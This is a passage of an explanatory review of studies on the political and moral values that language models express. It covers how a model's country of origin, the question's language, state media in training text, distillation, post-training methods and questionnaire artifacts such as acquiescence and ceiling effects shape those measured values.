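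Censorship can affect a model by removing text from the web before anyone trains on it, or by leading a company to train its model to avoid a subject. The refusals fit the second explanation better. A model trained only on official accounts of an event would normally repeat them, so a refusal suggests that somebody trained the model to refuse or added a filter. Errors could come from either cause.

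### Why origin matters for some questions

Other studies find that a developer's country has almost no effect. The American and Chinese models in Huang and colleagues' study had nearly identical value profiles on the Reddit scenarios, and tests with Smartvote found no effect of country.

Both kinds of result can be right if origin changes the answers only on particular subjects. Let $s$ be the share of a questionnaire that concerns such subjects. The average gap between two models is then

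$$\bar d = s\,d_{\text{sensitive}}+(1-s)\,d_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose that a Chinese and an American model's answers differ by 2 points on a five-point scale when a question concerns Chinese politics, and by 0.1 points otherwise. On the PVQ, which has no questions about Chinese politics, the average gap would be 0.1 points. If one question in fifty were about Chinese politics, the average gap would rise only to 0.14, an increase that a researcher could easily miss. On a set like Pan and Xu's, in which every question concerns Chinese politics, the average gap would be 2 points.

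The Economist's results fit this account. The models differed widely on whether Taiwan is an independent country, with the Chinese model strongly opposed to the idea, but they all agreed about same-sex marriage. Mediafax adds that many Chinese models gave progressive answers on civil rights and gun control. When the journalists asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was furthest to the left and disagreed outright, while Claude partly disagreed, ChatGPT partly agreed and Grok mostly agreed.

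A Washington Post test supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Even Arya, which the social media company Gab markets as conservative, leaned left more often than not. But Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Google presumably trains on much the same web text as its rivals, so Gemini's even-handed answers more likely come from how Google trains it to handle politics.

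The models differ on more than sensitive subjects. The regional gaps that Buyl and colleagues found come partly from equality and minority rights, which are general political questions. The Economist also gave the models questions from a survey of American voters, and only DeepSeek V3.2 gave socially conservative answers. One conservative model doesn't establish a national pattern, particularly when the positions of DeepSeek's models vary so much.

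### One model in several languages

Asking a model the same question in different languages is a useful test of how training text affects its answers. The model's size, design and training stay the same, but its answer probably draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. However, translation can change what a question means, and the language also reveals something about the person asking. A model may give a Turkish speaker the opinions it associates with Turkish speakers, as it would if told to answer as one.

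Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to seven openly available models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the request in each. In nearly every model, the English answers were left-libertarian. The paper concludes that English produces the most left-libertarian answers, but makes a weaker claim in its detailed results, where English is "among the most extreme" languages in two of the larger models. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers were often closer to the centre or further right. In the smaller of the two Cohere Aya models tested, the Turkish answers fell in the authoritarian-right quadrant.

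Missing answers could cause part of this pattern. The larger Aya model gave unusable answers 0.7% of the time in English and 24.8% of the time in Persian. A table in the paper labels these figures as counts, and 24.8 of the 62 propositions would be 40%. The scoring formula adds a positive constant to both axes. If unanswered propositions add nothing, a test with no usable answers would score as right of centre and authoritarian, so missing answers would move a language out of the left-libertarian quadrant for reasons unrelated to politics.

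Missing answers can't fully explain the differences between languages. The largest Qwen model answered almost every question, yet 43 of the 91 pairs of languages differed significantly on the social axis and 33 on the economic axis. Turkish answers were also rarely missing in any of the models.

The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with the idea that text in each language teaches a model different politics. In the smaller Aya model, the languages are scattered over several quadrants, but in the larger one nearly all of them cluster tightly on the libertarian left. Gurgurov and colleagues point out that more pairs of languages differ significantly in larger models, and interpret this as finer political distinctions. But the number of significant differences also rises when a model's answers vary less from one wording to the next, even if the languages move closer together. The cluster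 suggests that larger models express one political position across languages. They could have learned it from English text or from post-training, but Gurgurov and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell which from their results.

A larger shift appears in languages further from the Western web. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. GPT models gave libertarian-left answers in English and authoritarian-left answers in the Pakistani languages, so they kept the usual economic lean but not the social one. The results aren't directly comparable, because the models took the original Political Compass in English but a version adapted to Pakistani culture in the other languages. A classifier also converted the models' written opinions into degrees of agreement,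 and it may make more mistakes in Balochi than in English.

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave 260 items from the World Values Survey to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. If the models share training text, they would be expected to shift in the same direction when the language changes, which would explain this result.

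That result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that a Chinese PVQ gave nearly the same profiles as the English one. The results probably differ because the studies used different questions and compared the answers differently. The World Values Survey covers religion, government and national institutions, and Chinese and English texts differ more on these than on whether kindness matters. Han and Liu also compared answers to individual items, and changes on single items can disappear when answers are averaged into a profile of ten values.

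### State media in the training text

None of these comparisons shows which texts are responsible. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one kind of text from its source to the models' answers. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from a state-approved news app. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

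More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the collection through other websites.

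Developers don't publish the training text of models such as GPT-4o and Claude, so the researchers tested whether these models had memorized text from state media by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from Chinese web pages.

Waight and colleagues then took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. They gave each version the same kind of English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets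 had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This is direct evidence that pre-training text can change political answers and that the change can survive post-training. The 80% is how often the answer moved in the government's favour, not how far it moved. Llama 2 is also small, and its limited knowledge of Chinese probably made it easier to shift.

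Waight and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the answer from the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer from the Chinese question about half the time. With a language model as judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results.

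A comparison of 37 countries extends the pattern beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that each country's own media should make up much of the text in that language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the local language. The researchers got the same result when they replaced English with Chinese or Spanish, and when they used newer models. They acknowledge that this part of the evidence is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, and people there may write differently about their leaders for reasons other than media control.

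Shared training text is the most plausible reason OpenAI's and Anthropic's models change in the same direction. The two companies compete and post-train their models separately, and neither has an obvious reason to make its model more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese. This evidence only concerns opinions about governments, on which state media repeat the same phrases many times. It doesn't show that the preference for benevolence over power, or the left-libertarian lean in English, also comes from shared text.

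An older experiment addresses that lean more directly. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues trained models further on partisan texts. They also gave the Political Compass test to 14 models of the time, and according to Gurgurov and colleagues, the models related to BERT were more conservative than the GPT models. The study is mainly of historical interest because its models are far smaller or older than current assistants.

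Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the left-libertarian lean comes from English-language news, academic writing and social media that lean liberal, and that larger models absorb the pattern more fully. This conjecture is reasonable, but testing it would require an experiment like the one with Llama 2, in which researchers vary the political balance of the English training text and keep the post-training the same.

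### Training on other models' outputs

Models can also become similar by learning from one another. In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers also use models to write practice questions and example answers (synthetic data) and to judge a new model's responses. People also post chatbot-written text on the web, and developers may collect it to train later models.

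Levine and colleagues say that distillation and synthetic data indirectly relate modern models to one another. They document this process in detail in their own work, where Talkie learned from Claude's judgements and from conversations with Claude. The lists in the earlier version's answers show that a modern habit of style can enter a model trained on almost no modern text, but they don't show that values enter in the same way. The judge rated how well Talkie followed instructions, so its ratings would have changed Talkie's values only if answers with modern values also tended to score higher.

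This process may explain much of the similarity between the models in the questionnaire studies, but that is conjecture. The near match between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on The Economist's map would fit this explanation, but it would equally fit shared web text or similar instructions to the people who rate answers, which is how Tunguz explains it. DeepSeek V4 Flash's distant position shows that such a resemblance need not last from one model to the next.

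The explanations lead to different predictions. If distillation matters, a model should resemble the model whose outputs it was trained on more than it resembles others trained on the same web pages. Models built before chatbots were common should also be less alike than later ones, once researchers control for size and post-training. Testing the first prediction requires records of which model outputs each developer used.

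The records exist for Talkie, and a test would take little work. Researchers could give Talkie the World Values Survey after each of its three stages of post-training and see whether its answers become more secular once Claude is involved. Levine and colleagues also hope to replace Claude with their own vintage models as judges. If a later Talkie trained this way gives more traditional answers than the present one, the difference would be a first estimate of how much Claude's judgements changed the present model's values.

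## Comparing models before and after post-training

Models from different developers differ in both pre-training and post-training, so a gap between their answers could come from either. Giving Talkie the survey at successive checkpoints (copies saved after each stage of training) would keep its size, design and pre-training text the same, so any change in its answers would have to come from the post-training in between. But post-training also teaches a model to answer questions at all, and that can look like a change of opinion.

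### Why a base model is hard to survey

A base model may continue a questionnaire instead of answering it. Researchers can avoid this by reading off the probability of each option's letter, but the numbers may mean very little. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) measures how evenly models spread their probability over the $k$ options of a question, using normalized entropy:

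$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\ln p_j$$

Normalized entropy is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1 if every option is equally likely. Base models' entropy tended to rise with size, and in the larger ones it was often the same as for a random choice, regardless of the question or how Americans had answered it. These figures don't correct for the order of the options, which also affects them. Larger models predict text better, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain their higher entropy. The reason may be that a blank survey form contains little information about who is filling it in.

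Random answers pull a political score towards the centre. Suppose a model gives a meaningful answer with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random, that random picks average out to zero, and that its meaningful answers alone would put it at $S$. Its expected score is

$$S_{\text{obs}}=qS$$

A base model with $S=-4$ and $q=0.2$ scores −0.8. If post-training raises $q$ to 0.95 and leaves $S$ unchanged, the score becomes −3.8. This three-point shift to the left comes entirely from the model learning to answer. The effect enlarges every score by the same factor, so it can't move a model across the centre or explain why two assistants built on the same base model differ in direction.

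Researchers have tried several ways to get better answers from base models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares two openly available models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, at four stages from base model to finished assistant. The base models' prompts begin with three example questions and answers. Because examples also affect the style of a model's answers, the study uses two sets with the same content, one with lists and bold type and the other in plain text. Examples would be riskier in a values survey, because their answers could influence the values a model expresses as well as the format of its answers.

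### The first before-and-after comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared base models with models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had adapted using human feedback. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans and recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

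$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\left(1-\frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right)$$

Here $W_q$ is the least movement of probability along the scale needed to turn the model's answers to question $q$ into the group's, and $N_q$ is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1.

| Group's ideology | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, feedback) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, feedback) |
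|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift among OpenAI's models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. In the table, though, text-davinci-003 matches every group less well than davinci does. It is closest to liberals because its score fell less for them (by 0.053) than for the very conservative (by 0.111).

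Scores generally fall because text-davinci-003 gives one option a probability above 0.99 on most questions, and no group of people is that unanimous. If 60% of a group agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a model that always agrees scores 0.6, even though it shares the majority's view, while a model that chooses at random scores 0.9. High scores for base models are therefore weak evidence that those models have learned public opinion. Ada, the smaller of OpenAI's two base models, scores highest of the nine models for every one of these groups, as one would expect if answering at random raises scores.

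The sharper answers don't explain why the score fell twice as much for very conservative people as for liberals. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the mostly young and college-educated people OpenAI hired to rate answers for an earlier model. They don't claim that these raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. Even text-davinci-003 is closest to conservatives on religion.

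They also report that AI21's tuned model behaves much like a base model. Its scores still shift in the same direction as OpenAI's. The gap between scores for liberals and for the very conservative goes from −0.019 in the base model, j1-grande, to +0.010 in the tuned one, half the change between OpenAI's two models. The change may be smaller partly because j1-grande had already had some instruction training, which AI21 published too little to rule out.

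Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models, ten times each. On the Political Compass, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, nearly the same position as the newer models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study. The base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored near the centre on nearly every test.

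The base models were also mostly indistinguishable from a simulated respondent answering at random. On average, 42% of their responses were unusable, against 11% for the chat models. GPT-3.5 converted the written responses into test answers, and its conversions matched Rozado's own reading for 93% of the chat models' responses he checked but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado therefore calls this part of his results inconclusive. He says the lean could come from pre-training and become visible only once a model can answer, even if the later training is politically neutral. In that case, $q$ would rise and $S$ would not change.

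In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado found the same contrast between base and chat models in free text. Models asked for policy recommendations for the European Union made left-leaning proposals more than 80% of the time, and the base models' proposals were closer to the centre than the chat models'.

His clearer result is that later training can put a model almost anywhere. He trained three versions of GPT-3.5:

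- **LeftWingGPT** learned from 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning magazines and books, plus left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had written to political questions.
- **RightWingGPT** learned from 6.8 million tokens of the right-leaning equivalents.
- **DepolarizingGPT** learned from 17.1 million tokens, including material from a think tank that tries to combine both perspectives.

Each model moved to its intended region on the tests. Part of the training data consisted of answers to political questions, so this was close to training the models to take the tests. Still, the training used a tiny amount of data compared with pre-training, and the results show that a left-leaning assistant can become right-leaning without new pre-training.

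### Instruction tuning in matched pairs

Rozado's chat models came from many developers and his base models from two. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with assistants from the same families (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) and added two GPT models, for 11 in all. Their 89 statements came from the Political Compass and the political items of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each statement and a version with the opposite political meaning. Each model responded to all three versions, asked in ten ways and run three times, for a total of 88,110 responses.

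As in Löhr and colleagues' scoring, a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite counts as neutral. In all three open model families, the instruction-tuned models were further left than the base models. No model was clearly on the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and the most left-leaning models were only about halfway from the centre to the left end of the scale.

The base models' total scores were near zero, but those totals average over prompts that produced very different results. When prompted for an opinion, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored moderately left. When prompted with "please respond", it scored strongly right, while its chat version still scored left. The chat version's position was fairly stable, but without a stable base position to compare it with, it is hard to say how far tuning moved the model. Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that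 prompting may be a poor way to measure a base model's leanings. They also discarded about a third of all responses because their classifier wasn't confident enough about them.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares OLMo 3 at different stages of training. The results suggest that the model's political leanings are present before post-training, since its stances lean the same way at every checkpoint and differ only in strength. Overall, the models in the study favour a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and oppose liberal economic policy and restrictions on migration. The base version of OLMo 3 leans only weakly and has no statistically significant stance on two of eight policy issues. Another base model, Pythia-12B, leans slightly towards restricting migration, so not all base models lean the same way.

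A rise in $q$ would produce this pattern. The pattern also fits the results of Rozado and of Faulborn and colleagues, since a weak lean mixed with a lot of noise would look like neutrality on a short test. But training that strengthened a lean would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that post-training adds nothing.

### Supervised examples and preference training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, which follows, the model sees pairs of answers, one marked as better, and learns to produce answers like the better ones. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran both stages themselves and tested the model repeatedly during training.

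They started with four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The test was 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, which they had adapted from questions that people in 75 countries put to chatbots. Each checkpoint wrote five free-text answers per question. GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with its judgement on 92% of a sample of 100. The drift on a topic is the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints:

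$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s)$$

Bhatia and colleagues used two public data sets for the supervised stage. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of model-generated instructions and answers. The smaller Llama model became much more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat (+0.38), and most of that change happened in the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca (+0.15), but no more neutral (+0.01). The difference is explained by the content of the data sets, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

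Two assistants with the same base model thus ended up with different stances, which neither pre-training nor an improved ability to answer can explain. The larger WildChat shift is especially hard to attribute to better answering, because GPT-4o had no category for incoherent text and probably counted much of it as neutral, so greater coherence alone should have lowered the neutral share. The result is also direct evidence for one of the routes in the distillation argument, because a model that learns from GPT-3.5's replies takes on their neutrality without anyone intending it.

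Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training then changes little. They used two public data sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF (a collection of helpful and harmless answers), with three methods. PPO first trains a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjusts the assistant $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

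where $r$ is the predicted rating and the second term penalizes distance from the model as it was after supervised training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO does without a reward model and learns from the pairs directly, still measured against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. SimPO drops $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and stops pushing once the better answer leads by a set margin. The changes with UltraFeedback were:

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
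|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Some of these effects seem too large to call "minimal". SimPO's effect on climate change, for example, is larger than the +0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. The model also became less neutral in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, the shift was almost entirely toward support, the left-leaning side on these topics, while with DPO much of it was toward opposition. A better summary would be that supervised training has the larger effect and that preference training makes the model take sides more often. According to Bhatia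 and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, reports that supervised training is similarly dominant for safety behaviour.

The better and worse answers in a preference pair usually take the same position and differ in tone or length, so the data provide little signal for changing a model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition. PPO's penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and a smaller $\beta$ allowed more drift. Preference training can therefore change values when the two answers in a pair express different ones, but the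 size of the change depends heavily on the algorithm.

Together with the OLMo 3 result, this suggests that ordinary post-training affects how often a model takes a side more than which side it takes. Neither WildChat nor Alpaca turned the model against immigration. They mainly changed how often it took a side, and when it did, it took the usual one. Changing sides required data built for that purpose, such as Rozado's right-wing corpus. The evidence is thin, since it comes from small models and a few topics. Still, this pattern would explain why models from companies with very different post-training lean the same way but to different degrees.

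### Does training for harmlessness and honesty imply a left lean?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from the purpose of post-training. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers train assistants to be harmless, helpful and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These aims rest on care and fairness, which liberals emphasize, and developers' guidelines don't mention loyalty, authority or sanctity.
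3. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, and rejection of that consensus on climate change or vaccines is more common on the far right.
4. Base models have no lean of their own, so it must come from post-training.

He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. To link harm avoidance to the left, he cites studies that associate left-leaning governments with lower inequality, better public health and fewer international conflicts.

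The evidence for his claim about base models is weaker than he suggests. He cites Rozado and Faulborn et al., but Rozado explicitly declines to draw that conclusion, and the OLMo 3 base model already leans the same way as the post-trained assistant.

The evidence on harmlessness is mixed. In the most direct test, Bhatia and colleagues trained a Llama model on HH-RLHF, a data set made for harmlessness training, and the model's stances on abortion stayed stable. However, that model had already been trained on GPT-3.5's replies, so it may already have absorbed the effects of harmlessness training. A bigger problem is that the economic lean is the most consistent part of the political results, yet avoiding insults and exclusion doesn't imply any particular top tax rate. Harmlessness training might still affect economic answers through generalization. When Yuan and colleagues told models that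 they endorsed care or fairness, the models also moved well to the left on economics. This result could support Hagendorff's argument, but it comes from prompting, and training may not generalize in the same way.

The lack of guidelines about loyalty also doesn't fully explain why many of the larger models judge disloyalty more mildly than people do. If post-training ignored loyalty, models would keep whatever attitude they had learned from people's writing. Kirgis suggests that the milder judgments arise because dilemmas about loyalty often set it against honesty, which developers train for directly. For example, an employee who reports a friend's misconduct is honest but disloyal. On this view, honesty training could make a model's moral profile look liberal even if the training had no political content. One could test this by comparing vignettes in which loyalty requires concealment with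 those in which it doesn't.

Experiments support a link between training for honesty and a left-leaning model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several data sets of true and false statements, and these models tended to rate left-leaning statements higher. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had the same lean, and it was stronger in larger ones. But a left-leaning reward model doesn't guarantee a left-leaning assistant, since PPO keeps the assistant close to the model it started from. Fulay and colleagues also question whether these data sets represent truth well. A model that learns to accept climate science, which is a matter of fact, may also learn to prefer a carbon tax to nuclear power, which is a matter of opinion, because the same people tend to write both.

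Even if we grant every step, "must" is too strong, because one harmless and honest model without a left lean would refute it. RightWingGPT doesn't qualify, since Rozado didn't test whether it remained harmless or honest. Grok 4 lacks the economic lean, though one could dispute how well xAI aligned it. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better counterexample, since it nearly always presented both sides in the Washington Post's test. So is GPT-4, which was near the centre in Faulborn and colleagues' study and whose answers to Rozado often disclaimed any political preferences. Hagendorff replies that real neutrality amounts to indifference to harm. That may hold for questions about vaccines, but it is much less convincing for questions about the size of the state. A more defensible claim is that current methods make a left lean likely, particularly on cultural questions where the dispute is about who gets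 hurt.

### Post-training and human behaviour

If post-training takes models away from the average person, this should also show outside politics. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested it on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, for instance, people pressed a key to say whether "seaplane" was a real word. The model reads a participant's session up to a response, and the measure is how much probability it gives to what that person did next:

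$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(\text{response}_i\mid\text{session so far})$$

Lower scores are better. The method largely avoids the problem of surveying base models because it has them continue a transcript, which is what they learned to do.

Base models predicted people better than post-trained models in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models trained to handle images. These differences are small, but the gap for instruction-tuned models grew over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models also kept improving.

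Overconfidence alone could produce such a gap. If 70% of people choose A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an NLL of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.99 has an NLL of 1.39, although both rank A first. But the top-ranked responses of these two models would match people's choices equally often. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also did worse on this measure, so post-training also changes which response a model ranks first.

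The gap was largest in language experiments and in reasoning, where developers train models to give correct answers and people often give wrong ones. Few of these tasks concern values, so the results provide little evidence about benevolence or politics. Models can also become less like people without becoming more like each other, because two models can change in different directions from the same starting point. Further training doesn't necessarily cause this loss. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier version of the collection, predicted people better even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations.

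### Moving the average or creating a dominant factor

These studies mostly measure how far post-training moves a model, or the average of several. Whether it creates a dominant factor is a separate question. Suppose post-training turns base model $m$'s answer to item $i$, $b_{mi}$, into

$$x_{mi}=b_{mi}+\delta_i+t_m g_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is a change that all the models undergo, and $t_m$ is how far model $m$ also moves along a direction $g$ that they share. Since PCA leaves out what models have in common, $\delta_i$ doesn't affect the components, even if every assistant moves three points to the left. Post-training creates a dominant factor only if $t_m$ differs a lot from model to model.

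None of these studies measures that, though two results hint at it. Faulborn and colleagues found that some base models had different economic and cultural scores, while each instruction-tuned model's two scores were nearly equal. Near-equal scores would put the instruction-tuned models on a diagonal like the one on the Political Compass. But the study included only four base models, and noise alone would make two scores differ. Biedma and colleagues found an extra value dimension among base models, but this is weak evidence given the doubts about their method.

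Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that $t_m$ might be how readily a model takes a side. Their assistants differ largely in this, depending on the example answers they learned from. If commercial developers' examples differ in the same way, and most models lean in the same direction when they do take a side, the models will spread out along one line from the centre to the left-libertarian corner. Post-training would then have created a dominant factor by changing how readily models take a side, without giving them new values. This factor might differ from the one for claimed experience and social desirability, which Plisiecki and colleagues suspect also comes from post-training.

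A simple before-and-after PCA wouldn't settle the matter, because random answering distorts it in two ways. Among base models, noise spreads the variance over many directions and hides any factor they have, so a single component could appear to emerge after post-training just because the noise has gone. Pooling base models and assistants has the opposite problem. If each model's score is $q_m s_i$, with the same underlying positions $s_i$ for all, the deviations from the average are

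$$d_{mi}=(q_m-\bar q)\,s_i$$

and one component explains everything, although the models differ only in how coherently they answer.

The transcript method could avoid this problem. Researchers could show matched base and post-trained models part of a real person's completed values questionnaire and record the probabilities they assign to the remaining answers. Repeating this for many people and many pairs of models would produce one table for base models and another for post-trained models, with similar amounts of noise. A PCA of each table would show whether post-training concentrates the differences between models in one direction.

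## Testing the questionnaires themselves

Like random answering, other answering habits can shape a test's results. If all models share a habit to the same degree, and it affects some items more than others, it gives every profile the same shape, so the models look alike. If the habit is stronger in some models than in others, PCA finds one component running through all the affected items, which is easy to mistake for a difference in values.

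### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Acquiescence is the simplest of these habits. Test designers control it with reversed items, which state the opposite of what the scale measures. Suppose a scale from 1 to 5 measures respect for rules with two items, "People should follow rules" and "People should ignore rules". The scorer subtracts the second answer from 6, so that a high number always means respect for rules. A model that answers 5 to both items scores

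$$\frac{5+(6-5)}{2}=\frac{5+1}{2}=3$$

which is the middle of the scale. If both items had praised rules, the same habit would have given it a 5, the score of a firm believer in rules.

The habit can also create a factor. Take three imaginary models that have no preference either way but differ in how readily they agree:

| | Answer to the statement | Answer to its opposite | Score with reversal | Score without reversed items |
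|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The balanced scale correctly shows no difference between the models. The unbalanced one spreads them over two points, and an unbalanced scale on any other subject would put them in the same order. Ten unbalanced questionnaires on unrelated subjects would therefore give a single component that explains all the variance.

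Reversed items protect the total score but not a factor analysis of the separate items. After reversal, the three models score 5, 4 and 3 on the first item and 1, 2 and 3 on the second. The two items correlate at −1, so one component again explains all the variance. Neither the PVQ nor the MFQ has reversed items. Centring removes much of the problem from PVQ scores, but many studies of models use uncentred MFQ scores.

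### When every model chooses the top of the scale

Suppose 50 models all give 6, the highest answer, to every prosocial item on the PVQ. One model may only just have reached 6, while another would have answered 9 if the scale had allowed it. These items can't show how the models differ, and PCA can't use them because they have no variance. Plisiecki and colleagues drop such items for this reason.

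Items on which almost every model gives the top answer can mislead more than items on which every model does. If 49 models answer 6 and one answers 5, the average is 5.98 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so standardization turns the lower answer into a score of −7. If the same model also answers 5 on nine other prosocial items and the other 49 answer 6, all ten columns correlate perfectly, and the analysis produces a strong prosocial factor that reflects only one model's slightly lower answers.

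Personality scores show how near real models come to this. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives averages over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory, which scores five broad personality traits from 1 to 5, alongside published results for people:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
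| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

On openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the three models are within 0.15 points of each other, and each scores roughly one human standard deviation from the average person, in the direction that people admire. This is consistent with a partial ceiling, although an average of 4.27 still leaves some room above it. On extraversion, the two newer models score close to people, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is more than 0.6 points away from them. All three models come from OpenAI, so the table can't show whether other developers' models would have similar scores.

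### Choosing the answer that looks good

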